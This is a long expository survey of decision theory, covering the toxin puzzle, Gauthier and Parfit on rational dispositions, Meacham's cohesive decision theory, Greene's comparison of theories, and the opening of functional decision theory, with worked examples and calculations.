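| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Never intend to drink | $0 |
| Intend to drink, then drink | $990,000 |
| Intend to drink, then leave the vial | $1,000,000 |

Gauthier compares the middle row with the top one and concludes that you should drink. He admits that the bottom row is better, and that a person could sincerely intend to drink and later not do it. But he says nobody can plan to do this, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. If you accept his view, you expect to find drinking rational in the morning, so you can form the intention tonight.

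To persuade people who find this mad, Gauthier imagines that just before midnight you could have yourself tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If this would convince the donor of your intention, a million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink avoids the miserable night, so he thinks it must be rational too. His imagined opponent agrees that it would be rational to make up your mind, if you could, but still says that drinking is irrational. The opponent has a point, because the couch shows that it can be rational to remove a later choice, and a person tied to it has no decision to make when the toxin is released. It doesn't follow that someone who is still free to refuse the toxin should drink it.

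Michael Bratman reaches the opposite conclusion, although he gives plans an important role in rational life. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he points out that people often settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later, which helps them organise their activities and coordinate with others. Such plans would be of little use if people dropped them whenever something else looked slightly better. But according to his "linking principle", an agent should form an intention only if the agent expects that it will be rational to carry it out.

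Bratman also requires that the agent would not regret having stuck to her plan. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) state this condition in two parts: when the plan was over, she would be glad if she had kept her resolution, and she would regret it if she hadn't. Someone who resolves to have only one glass of wine before a concert may want a second when the bottle comes round. The next day she will be glad if she stopped at one and sorry if she didn't, so she should keep her resolution even though her preference has temporarily shifted. Drinking the toxin fails both parts, because she would end the day ill and no richer than if she had left it alone, and she would have nothing to regret if she didn't drink it. Drinking is therefore not rational, and by the linking principle she can't rationally form the intention to drink either.

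In the table, Bratman's condition compares the middle row with the bottom one, because the agent can still choose between those two in the afternoon. Gauthier compares the middle row with the top one, although by then she can no longer choose never to have had the intention. He needs some further reason why an option she can no longer choose should guide an act whose consequences are all in the future.

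The linking principle can be stricter or looser. Holton (2009), in lecture notes titled *Strength of Will*, gives two versions. The strong version forbids an intention if the agent believes that, if she reconsidered it at the time of action, she should revise it. The weak version forbids it only if she believes that she should both reconsider and revise it. Under the weak version, someone who has good reason not to reopen settled questions could form intentions that she should revise if she reconsidered them. This hardly helps with the toxin, because a person with a million dollars in the bank and a painful drink in front of her has an excellent reason to reconsider.

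### A box for people who are not trying

Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention that a well-informed agent can't form just to get the money. A predictor could go further and pay people only if they aren't trying to get the money. Neither Elster nor Kavka describes such a predictor. The case below is constructed from their work.

A predictor with an excellent record invites people to visit him one at a time. The day before each visit, he puts $1,000,000 in a box if he predicts that the visitor will not be trying to get the million, and otherwise leaves it empty. A courier brings the sealed box to her home the day after the visit, whatever she does during it. While she is there, she can get $1,000 on the spot by handing in a form headed "Request for money". She knows all this.

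"Not trying" is ambiguous. It may name an act, in this case leaving the form blank. It may name a motive, so that the box is full only for someone who leaves the form blank and does so for some reason other than the million. Or it may name a procedure, so that the box is full for anyone who decides what to do without comparing expected payoffs. Three visitors show that these conditions differ:

| Visitor | Act | Motive | Procedure |
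|---|---|---|---|
| Anna leaves the form blank because she has calculated that people who do so usually get the million. | Full | Empty | Empty |
| Ben leaves it blank because he has weighed $1,000 against his dislike of asking strangers for money, and the dislike counts for more. | Full | Full | Empty |
| Clara hands it in because she signs any form that people put in front of her. | Empty | Empty | Full |

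If the condition is about the act, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Leaving the form blank corresponds to taking one box, and handing it in corresponds to taking both. The story is consistent, and an informed visitor who wants money can meet the condition on purpose, as Anna does. She is trying very hard to get the million in the everyday sense, but that doesn't matter to this predictor. As in Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree. EDT recommends leaving the form blank, and CDT recommends handing it in.

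The condition about motives is closer to Kavka's puzzle. It is consistent, because Ben meets it. He is also fully informed, and he may want the million as much as Anna does. Wanting the money doesn't disqualify him, because a person can want something without acting for its sake. Someone who would love an inheritance might visit her aunt because she enjoys the company. But a visitor to the predictor can't meet the condition by leaving the form blank in order to get paid, because she would then be acting for the million. She can tell herself that asking for money is distasteful, but if the million is her real motive, the predictor will have foreseen that too.

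EDT and CDT can't tell her to have Ben's motive, because they rank acts and her acts are still only to hand in the form or leave it blank. CDT recommends handing it in, unless she dislikes asking for money enough to give up $1,000. For EDT, the answer depends on what she thinks her motive would be. Let r be her probability that, if she leaves the form blank, she will be doing it for some reason other than the million. Assume for simplicity that the predictor makes no mistakes and that she doesn't mind asking for money. Then

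V(blank) = r × $1,000,000

V(hand in) = $1,000

and EDT recommends leaving the form blank if r is more than .001.

Suppose she starts with r at .1. EDT then values leaving the form blank at $100,000, far more than the $1,000 she would get for handing it in. But if she leaves it blank because of this calculation, she does so for the million, and r should have been close to 0. With r close to 0, EDT recommends handing in the form. She might then reason that if she left it blank despite this recommendation, she couldn't be doing it for the million, so r would be high after all. Whether the reasoning stops depends on how much she trusts herself to avoid mistakes. If she expects that she would leave the form blank only in a muddled last attempt to win the million, r stays low, and she hands in the form and takes the $1,000. If she is certain that she would never make that mistake, no value of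 r is stable.

Suppose Ben would give up $2,000 to avoid asking for money. If he follows CDT, he leaves the form blank because of this dislike alone, since CDT's ranking doesn't depend on how likely the million is, and he finds a million dollars in the box. If he followed EDT, he would also leave the form blank, but the million would be by far his strongest reason. A strict predictor might count this as acting for the money and leave the box empty.

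If the condition is about the procedure, the predictor ignores whether the visitor hands in the form. The story is again consistent, because Clara meets the condition and gets $1,001,000. If a visitor knows how she is deciding, EDT and CDT both recommend that she hand in the form, since the box's contents are then the same whether or not she does. A visitor who works this out gets $1,000, while Clara hands in the form out of habit. If a decision theory is only a standard for acts, as Meacham takes it to be, Clara has done what both theories require and lost nothing by it. The calculating visitor loses the million by consulting the theories, even though she did nothing they advised against.

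An informed visitor might try to use such a procedure on purpose, deciding on arrival to sign whatever is in front of her because people who act on simple rules leave with a million. If the predictor looks only at the rule she applies to the form, she gets the million by trying to get it. But if he looks at how she came to adopt the rule, he will find that she compared the expected payoffs of different rules, and he will leave the box empty.

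### Prizes that nobody can aim at, and stories that cannot be true

Lewis argued that a story is contradictory if a predictor in it announces that he will pay for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. The procedure condition would describe such a story if "non-maximising" meant performing the act that EDT ranks lower given everything the visitor knows about the prize.

The story about motives, by contrast, is consistent. The predictor can be perfectly accurate, every visitor can know the terms, and some visitors can find a million dollars in the box. But a perfectly accurate predictor can't have filled the box of a visitor who leaves the form blank for the sake of the million. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, she can find the money, but because of his mistake rather than her plan. Kavka's story is also consistent, since Ted can win and so can a person who is confused about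 the terms.

The unstable values of r don't make the predictor's terms contradictory, because Ben can visit the same predictor under the same terms and go home to a full box. Goldstein and Cave's *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination and Newcomb's Puzzle* groups these three problems together because each makes the reasoning of the person who faces it unstable. Such instability may show that an agent with certain beliefs about herself can't reach a settled view.

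Under the motive condition, interviewing the winners to learn how they won would be an example of Elster's intellectual fallacy, because their money is evidence that they were not using a method for getting it. A visitor who read the interviews and copied the winners in order to win would leave the form blank, and the box would be empty.

### Pills, habits and forgetting

The visitor may have other options if she hears about the offer early enough. Suppose that she learns of the motive condition a week before the predictor examines her. She can buy a pill that makes people dislike asking for money for a few days, so that they leave such forms blank for that reason. It costs $50,000 and works half the time. Ignoring the $1,000 for the form, taking the pill is worth

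0.5 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $450,000

EDT and CDT both recommend taking the pill because, like binding oneself to one-boxing in advance, it causes the predictor to find what he is looking for. The agent chooses the pill as an ordinary means to getting the million, just as an insomniac takes medicine to get to sleep.

This is an earlier decision, with options the visitor no longer has when she is looking at the form. If the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, CDT advises against the pill, because it costs $50,000 and can't change what is inside. EDT may still recommend the pill if the predictor would have foreseen her taking it. To justify the price, taking the pill would have to raise her probability of getting the million by about five percentage points.

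The pill gives the visitor a new motive. If she arranges to forget the offer, she is no longer informed when she chooses. If she trains herself for months to sign forms without thinking, she may still know about the million and want it, but she no longer calculates, which is what the procedure condition requires. Ted's curse has a similar effect in the toxin puzzle, except that he didn't acquire it to win money.

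Whether these routes work depends on how far back the predictor looks. If he examines only the visitor's state of mind when she has the form in front of her, the pill is well worth taking. But he may also disqualify anyone who took a pill or acquired a habit to win the prize, much as Kavka's billionaire forbids hypnotists and deliberate forgetting. Then only people who came to be that way for other reasons will find the million. A sleeping pill, by contrast, works just as well for a person who took it in order to sleep.

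## Does a profitable disposition make the act rational? Parfit, Gauthier and their successors, 1982 to 2018

A person has a good reason to take a pill that changes her motives if the new motives will win her a prize. She may later act on those motives in a way that is bad for her, and Derek Parfit and David Gauthier disagreed about whether such an act is rational. Gauthier argued for many years that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is beneficial to have. If he was right, a decision theory can require a person facing Newcomb's boxes to leave the $1,000, because people who are disposed to leave it get rich. Parfit thought that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

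### Causing oneself to be irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that her own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. This can result from incompetence, which is not a flaw in the theory. For example, a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may keep getting caught. Parfit is interested in people who never do what is worse for them and whose lives go worse because they have that disposition.

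One of Parfit's examples is a writer called Kate, who believes that only happiness is good for her. She enjoys her work because her strongest desire is to write good books. The same desire makes her work until she collapses and becomes depressed for a while. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid the collapses but find writing boring, which would be worse. Each bout of overwork is therefore irrational by her own standard, but getting rid of the desire that causes it would be irrational too.

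According to Parfit, the Self-interest Theory does not condemn itself here. The theory holds that the supremely rational disposition is never to act against one's own interests. But the aim it gives Kate is a good life, and having that disposition is not part of the aim. It therefore tells her to keep her desire. If she got rid of it and was bored, she would be like a patient who dies after ignoring her doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate.

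Parfit bases a more violent example on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs the robber to continue. Threats are now useless, and the robber can only run away.

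Parfit says that on any plausible theory it was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is very irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". It follows that a person can't always avoid acting irrationally, since the man would also have acted irrationally by not taking the drug. Under the Self-interest Theory, he should take the drug and, a minute later, stop behaving like a madman, but taking the drug makes him unable to stop.

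### The threat and the coconut

The man in the robbery is insane when he acts, but Parfit's next case involves someone who can still reason. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide a disposition from the other. One of them makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. Killing him wouldn't free her, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number.

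She frees herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the consequences, and by making herself believe that this is always rational. He can see that threats no longer work on her, so he stops making them. One day he forgets and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and he carries out the threat.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer and to acquire the belief that went with it. But he thinks it was irrational for her to refuse to hand over the coconut, because she knew that refusing would be disastrous for her and better for no one.

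Parfit adds an argument about beliefs. Suppose the Self-interest Theory tells people to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, its recommending the belief gives no support to the belief. A theory might even tell everyone to stop believing it. Parfit does not count this against the theory either, since the theory could still be the best one.

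The bomb's owner resembles Newcomb's predictor because he forecasts how she would respond to a threat and threatens her only if he expects her to give in. His mistake leaves her facing a choice that her disposition was supposed to prevent, much like a committed one-boxer who sees that a transparent box is empty.

Chappell, in the forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, uses a version of this story against the view that people should act on the dispositions they would wish to have. Chappell argues that a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer's million wishes he had had her disposition when the predictor examined him and had then taken both boxes anyway, so he does not envy her choice. One commenter objected that the post's examples punish people for how they think, while the theories it attacks are meant for situations in which only what a person would do matters. This is a fair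 reply to one example, in which a demon tortures anyone above a minimum level of rationality, but it doesn't answer the bomb story, in which the threatener cares only about what his victim would do.

### Gauthier's commitments

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Greene quotes, Gauthier calls his proposal "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". On this view, a disposition is rational if an agent who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as she would get with any other disposition, and acts that express a rational disposition are also rational. Gauthier used this to argue that it is rational to keep a fair agreement even when breaking it would bring more utility. McClennen notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (online 2009) that the argument doesn't depend on Gauthier's separate account of what makes an agreement fair. Gauthier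 wrote "We are unmoved" of Parfit's objection and accepted what the argument implies about the coconut.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier explains the appeal of the idea with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by helping her. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he won't return her help. He knows this, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will. Because she is a good judge of sincerity, a false assurance wouldn't persuade her, and he harvests alone.

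An objector much like Parfit would advise the farmer to acquire the false belief that it is rational to return help. Gauthier thinks this advice rests on a mistaken comparison between acting and believing. Each belief is judged by whether it is true, whatever good or harm it does. The objector assumes that each act is similarly judged by whether it is best for the agent from then on, but Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard. As with the toxin, he judges an act by the way of deliberating that leads to it, and he counts the assurances that this way of deliberating makes possible among its benefits. He grants that the objector's position is consistent, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat rational deliberation as self-defeating when another account avoids this.

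In the same 1994 article, Gauthier gave up part of his earlier view. He had held that it is rational to carry out a commitment if it was rational to make it and the circumstances are the ones the agent foresaw. He now added the condition he applies to the toxin case, that carrying out the commitment must leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. The farmer passes this test, since helping and being helped is better than harvesting alone. Threats usually fail it. Suppose a woman threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair if her neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and he stops anyway. Without the threat, she would have maintained the lane by herself, which she prefers to having no usable lane, so carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than never having made it. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and he acknowledged that his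 defence was mistaken on the new account.

The new test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, chance decides how costly it will be for the farmer to return his neighbour's help. With probability .8 he ends up with 8 units of utility if he returns it, and with probability .2 he ends up with 0. If they harvest separately he gets 5. A firm assurance is worth

.8 × 8 + .2 × 0 = 6.4

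to him, so he would like to give one. But if his luck is bad, keeping his word would leave him with 0 instead of 5, and the test releases him. He can sincerely promise only to help if his luck is good. That promise is worth .8 × 10 + .2 × 0 = 8 to his neighbour, who gets 9 by harvesting separately. She turns him down, and he gets 5.

To recover part of what his position has lost, Gauthier lets an agent assess a whole policy. A firm may lose money by retaliating against a particular competitor for cutting prices and still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliating. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the policy could ever gain. He concedes that an agent who successfully acts on her reasons still can't be sure of doing what is best as judged from every point in time.

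An agent can apply this account by checking her commitments before she picks an act. The 1986 view is harder to see as guidance of this kind, as one of Parfit's later examples shows.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers Gauthier's earlier work and an essay from about the same time as *Assure and Threaten*. He first asks when a disposition has to be profitable. Gauthier had at first required only that the agent, when she acquired the disposition, reasonably expected to benefit from it. He later required that acquiring it had in fact made her life go better, and under that requirement the islander would not have to die over a coconut.

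Parfit therefore changes the story so that the islander would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. Her disposition has done her more good than harm, so on the revised view she should still refuse and be blown up. Parfit sees no reason why she should die for a disposition just because it once saved her life. The example is also a problem for the policies in *Assure and Threaten*, since she is better off than if she had never adopted a policy of ignoring threats.

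Gauthier could instead require that the disposition benefit the agent when she acts. The islander could then rationally give up the coconut. But suppose a trustworthy person has already received what she was promised in a bargain and could secretly break her own promise. At that moment she would be better off without her trustworthiness, so it would be rational for her to break the promise, which Gauthier wanted to deny.

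Parfit also returns to the robbery. Gauthier had said that the drugged man's acts were rational because they helped to convince the robber that threats were useless. In Parfit's new version, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards has any good effect. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If acts are rational whenever they come from a profitable disposition, these acts are rational. But "rational" can't then describe advice that the man is following, and at most an observer could apply the word to him. The example counts less against *Assure and Threaten*, because its account is about commitments and ways of deliberating, and the man is hardly deliberating.

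The two also disagreed about whether a policy justifies the acts that go with it. David Lewis had accepted that intending to retaliate against a nuclear attack could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that such policies don't require the acts. The intention deters an attacker, and retaliation would be an unwelcome side-effect of having it. Similarly, Newcomb's predictor fills the box because he foresees one-boxing. If the agent could have the one-boxer's disposition and still take both boxes, she would get $1,001,000. An accurate predictor makes this very unlikely, but a causal decision theorist can still regard the $1,000 left behind as the price of the disposition.

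### Does a theory recommend itself?

Parfit was willing to accept a theory that recommends following a different one. In 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes, Brian Skyrms had raised the general question of whether a decision theory recommends its own use. Choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to it.

Meacham makes this precise with comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent might face. Given an agent's credences and utilities, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

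No theory should have to pass this test for every agent. Someone who expects to forget what she knows, or to stop caring about other people, may rightly prefer a strategy that her future self won't choose. Someone may also expect to depart from the theory. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, but if she expects to drink, she should stay at home. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same values and stick to the theory.

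Even for these agents, EDT and CDT sometimes fail. EDT fails in the transparent-box case. It recommends that an agent who has looked inside take both boxes, but before she looks, it ranks the strategy of taking one box whatever she sees above the strategy of following EDT.

Meacham's example for CDT, which has no predictor, comes from a 2004 article by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her all of them by the end of two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 a unit of utility to her, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

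Eve believes that taking one piece has no bearing on which others she takes. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her. If she is going to take only finitely many others, accepting this one won't get her expelled. Either way she gains by accepting it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so CDT and EDT both tell her to accept them all, and she ends up with

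(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9.

She would have 0 if she refused every piece and almost 1 if she took the first hundred and then stopped. An agent using CDT to choose a strategy in advance would rank stopping after a hundred pieces far above what CDT's followers do.

It doesn't follow that Eve should refuse the piece in front of her. Self-recommendation compares strategies from an earlier standpoint, but she is deciding whether to take one piece. She can use the comparison to decide what to do only if she can choose a strategy and be sure of carrying it out.

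### The binding defence

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made this point in defence of Eve's theory. They said that she is expelled because she can't bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit herself to a future course of action, and not because her theory is at fault. Meacham states their view as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

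Binding here means having extra acts to choose from, not having a strong will. A strong will would not help Eve, because a strong-willed follower of CDT or EDT would still follow the theory when Satan offered the next piece. With binding acts available, she can commit at the start to taking a hundred pieces or a thousand. No number is best, since one more piece is always slightly better. Meacham therefore lets the theory permit any choice that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1.

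Binding also lets a follower of EDT commit to taking only one box before she looks into the transparent boxes. It helps a follower of CDT less in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. Nothing she does can cause him to have filled the box, so CDT tells her not to bind herself to one-boxing.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, a very reliable predictor, will be waiting in the city he has predicted the man will choose. Whenever the man settles on one city, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other, so CDT's recommendation keeps changing. Some defenders replied that the man could toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of surviving if Death couldn't predict the coin. But having such a coin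 changes the decision problem, and CDT still needs a recommendation for a man without one. Similarly, saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is saying that she would be fine in a different situation.

The defence would be stronger if no theory could save Eve without binding, because we can't reasonably blame a theory for failing to do the impossible. Meacham answers that some theories can save her without it. Greene adds that someone who cares only about what each act causes shouldn't be puzzled by Eve's fate. By that standard, every act on her way to disaster was the best one available, so he should accept the result. In any case, the Binding Principle is a rule for critics of decision theories. It doesn't help Eve, who can't bind herself and whose theory still recommends taking the next piece.

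### Choosing by a plan made earlier

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, does change what an agent should do when the time comes to act. In Greene's account, a resolute chooser works out which plan has the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later does what it specifies because she resolved to. If she hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made, she sees that a plan to take one box has higher expected utility than a plan to take both, so she resolves to take one and then does so. Eve could resolve to stop after a hundred pieces, and the theory would require her to stop.

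Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, needs no resolution. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It scores a comprehensive strategy CS as follows:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The formula resembles the one for ordinary expected utility, except that it evaluates strategies instead of single acts and uses the agent's initial credences ic and initial utilities iu instead of her current ones. The colon again allows either an evidential or a causal reading. In a second version, the agent uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

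Meacham prefers to understand an agent's initial credences as the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which need not be the ones she had as a baby. These credences determine which strategy is best. What she has learned since still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different evidence, and her evidence determines which part of the strategy applies to her.

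Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who always take one box and about people who always take both. Given that the agent faces this problem, the evidential version of cohesive decision theory assigns these two strategies the same values that EDT assigns to one-boxing and two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. According to the theory, she should therefore take only the first box, even if she can see that it is empty and that she will get nothing.

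Meacham admits that this is counterintuitive, and so is the theory's advice that the alcoholic should go to the bar even though she will probably drink. If someone asks why she should do what seemed reasonable given her initial credences rather than her current ones, he replies that they are assuming the standard theory of what is reasonable.

Parfit's coconut raises the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the islander values freedom at 100, slavery at 10 and death at 0. She thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the bomb's owner will threaten a known threat-ignorer by mistake. A strategy of ignoring threats is worth .99 × 100 + .01 × 0 = 99, and giving in is worth 10. She can't plan to give in only when he makes a mistake, because he would see that threats work on her. Cohesive decision theory, applied from a standpoint before any threats, requires her to refuse him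 the coconut and die if he does threaten her. Parfit would call this irrational. A defender would say that she dies by following a strategy that almost always keeps people like her free.

Both theories give an agent instructions at the moment of choice. McClennen's has a special instruction only for an agent who has made a resolution, while Meacham's applies to anyone. But Meacham's theory permits Eve to stop without requiring it, because no finite number of pieces is best. However many pieces she has taken, some nearly ideal strategy includes one more, so she could follow a different permitted strategy each time and still lose Eden.

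### Acts or theories as the variable

To explain why people disagree about these cases, Greene compares decision theorists to researchers who test medicines. A researcher changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures its effect on another. Decision theorists do the same in thought experiments, where the independent variable can be either the agent's act or the theory she uses.

If we change the act in Newcomb's problem and hold fixed everything the act can't affect, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead change the agent's theory, starting at a time when the agent can still adopt one, the prediction changes too, and agents with a one-boxing theory usually get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view someone can think in causal terms throughout and still favour one box, even when the boxes are transparent.

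The distinction doesn't support every theory that recommends one-boxing. In the Smoking Lesion, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a condition that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the condition, so smokers do better in both experiments. If she follows a theory that recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the condition, she gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer.

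Greene prefers to test theories. An agent may do badly because she is weak, misinformed or unlucky, but he thinks it would be odd if her rationality were a further handicap. His test therefore assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. It also leaves out problems whose payoffs refer to the theory itself, since we learn nothing about how good CDT is if a demon kills its followers. Greene is encouraged by Schelling's discussion of a game in which two people win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Schelling observed that they do much better by saying "heads" than by choosing at random, which is what standard game theory advises. He inferred that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational one, however people justify it.

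The earlier theories all fail this test. Greene restates Gauthier's original proposal as the rule that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. The rule doesn't specify which earlier time, although the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made. McClennen uses the time when the agent makes her resolution. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem she learns of the prediction only after it has been made, so she has made no resolution, and his theory recommends taking both boxes. Greene says Gauthier's 1994 account works when the agent needs to give an assurance but not when she needs to make a threat.

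Cohesive decision theory avoids the need for a warning but has its own problem with time. To get the Smoking Lesion right, Greene argues, it has to use the causal reading of its formula. Suppose that the predictor makes his prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. On the causal reading, a one-boxing strategy is better if noon is still to come, and a two-boxing strategy is better if it has passed. An agent with no evidence at all doesn't know what time it is. Let t be her probability that the prediction is still to come, and let the predictor be perfect. If it is to come, the one-boxing strategy gains her $999,000, and if not, it loses her $1,000. It is better when

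t × $999,000 > (1 − t) × $1,000, that is, when t > .001.

Greene gives the same threshold without the calculation. He doubts that such an agent has any definite probability for the time. Even if she has one, it could fall below .001 if the prediction comes early enough in the range of times when she might exist. The theory would then tell her to take both boxes, although agents with a one-boxing theory would still get rich.

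He accepts that his test has a limit. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, no theory she could adopt would affect the prediction. Comparing one-boxers and two-boxers would then test whatever produced the agents and would not show which of them decide more rationally.

The test evaluates theories by their average results. Greene connects it to the agent's choice by saying that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the relevant experiment. An agent who knew which theory that was could follow it with the boxes in front of her, but Greene finds none of the existing candidates entirely satisfactory. A two-boxer can also object that the prediction has already been made and she can now choose only her act, not her theory. To tell her to take one box, Greene has to assume that an act is rational because it comes from a successful theory. Parfit's islander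 could defend her refusal in the same way, even though it would get her blown up over a coconut, since agents who follow a theory that recommends ignoring threats do better on average than agents who give in.

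## Choosing the output of one's own procedure: functional decision theory and its critics, 2008 to 2026

Two-boxers object that it is too late for a person facing Newcomb's boxes to choose a decision theory. Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) reply that she is choosing the output of the procedure she is using to decide. The predictor modeled that procedure, so the prediction varies with her choice.

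### Starting with the people who leave rich

The theory grew out of a view about what rationality is for. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky proposes starting with the agents who leave with the most money, developing a theory of which agents tend to do so, and working back from there to what is reasonable. Most philosophers who discuss Newcomb's problem instead start with an account of reasonable decisions and then ask how much money reasonable people get. Yudkowsky says that rational agents "should WIN", and winning can include making other people happy if that is what the agent wants. He would give up even Bayesian probability theory if it led its users to decisions that systematically earned them less.

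Yudkowsky adds a test based on envy. In James Joyce's version of the problem, Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the refusing type. But she says she wishes for Irene's options without endorsing her choice, because a thousand dollars was the most that someone of Rachel's type could get. Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent may envy another person's genes, if some being rewards genes, but should never envy another person's mere choice. Newcomb's predictor rewards everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision, so Rachel should make the choice she envies Irene for making.

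Chappell, who thinks that Rachel envies only Irene's disposition, also objected to working back from who does well to what is reasonable. Suppose a world contains both the demon in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, who tortures people for being too rational, and someone who pays people whenever they sincerely believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. In that world, this method would lead us to conclude that it is reasonable to think badly.

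The commenter replied that these theories are for situations in which only what an agent would do matters. That answers the objection. The demon's victims could not have saved themselves by choosing any particular act, and Yudkowsky had already set such cases aside in 2008. But the reply also narrows the criterion, because wealth now counts in favour of a way of deciding only if the wealth depends on the decisions.

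The discussion then turned to the word "ought". One participant said that only dispositions matter, because every act comes from one, and if a perfect predictor expects someone to take one box, she won't take both. A second restated this as an argument: a person with a one-boxing disposition can't take both boxes, "ought" implies "can", and so it is false that she ought to take both. The second participant then pointed out that, by the same argument, it is false that a two-boxer ought to take one box, or that someone with a fixed aversion to losses ought ever to maximise expected utility. The first answered that "ought" should apply to dispositions when the payoff depends directly on them. The second asked what use this was to an agent who can't run any algorithm except the one she has.

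### What the agent supposes

Under FDT, such an agent chooses the output of her algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had worked out a theory but would need a small book to explain it. He described it in a 2010 manuscript, *Timeless Decision Theory*, and FDT develops the same idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares take one argument from that manuscript. Suppose a follower of CDT can commit in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and to not smoking in the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. She will make the first commitment, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but not the second, because giving up smoking does nothing to prevent cancer. So the two problems differ even for her, although in both of them something outside her control has already settled whether she gets the large prize. Yudkowsky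 and Soares say the difference is that the predictor has a model of how she decides and the lesion doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's deliberation as one physical implementation of a mathematical function, her decision function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The predictor's model is, in effect, a second implementation. They compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. They call this relation to a shared function "subjunctive dependence". It includes ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, but excludes coincidences, such as both calculators happening to be pink.

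An agent who follows FDT decides in four steps:

1. She supposes that her decision function, given what she now believes and observes, has a certain output.
2. She changes everything that depends on that output, including her own act, the acts of any copies of her, and predictions made from a model of the function. She leaves everything else as it was.
3. She works out the expected utility of the resulting situation.
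4. She does the same for each possible output and then produces the best one.

She does not suppose that she is using some other procedure. She supposes that this one reaches a different conclusion.

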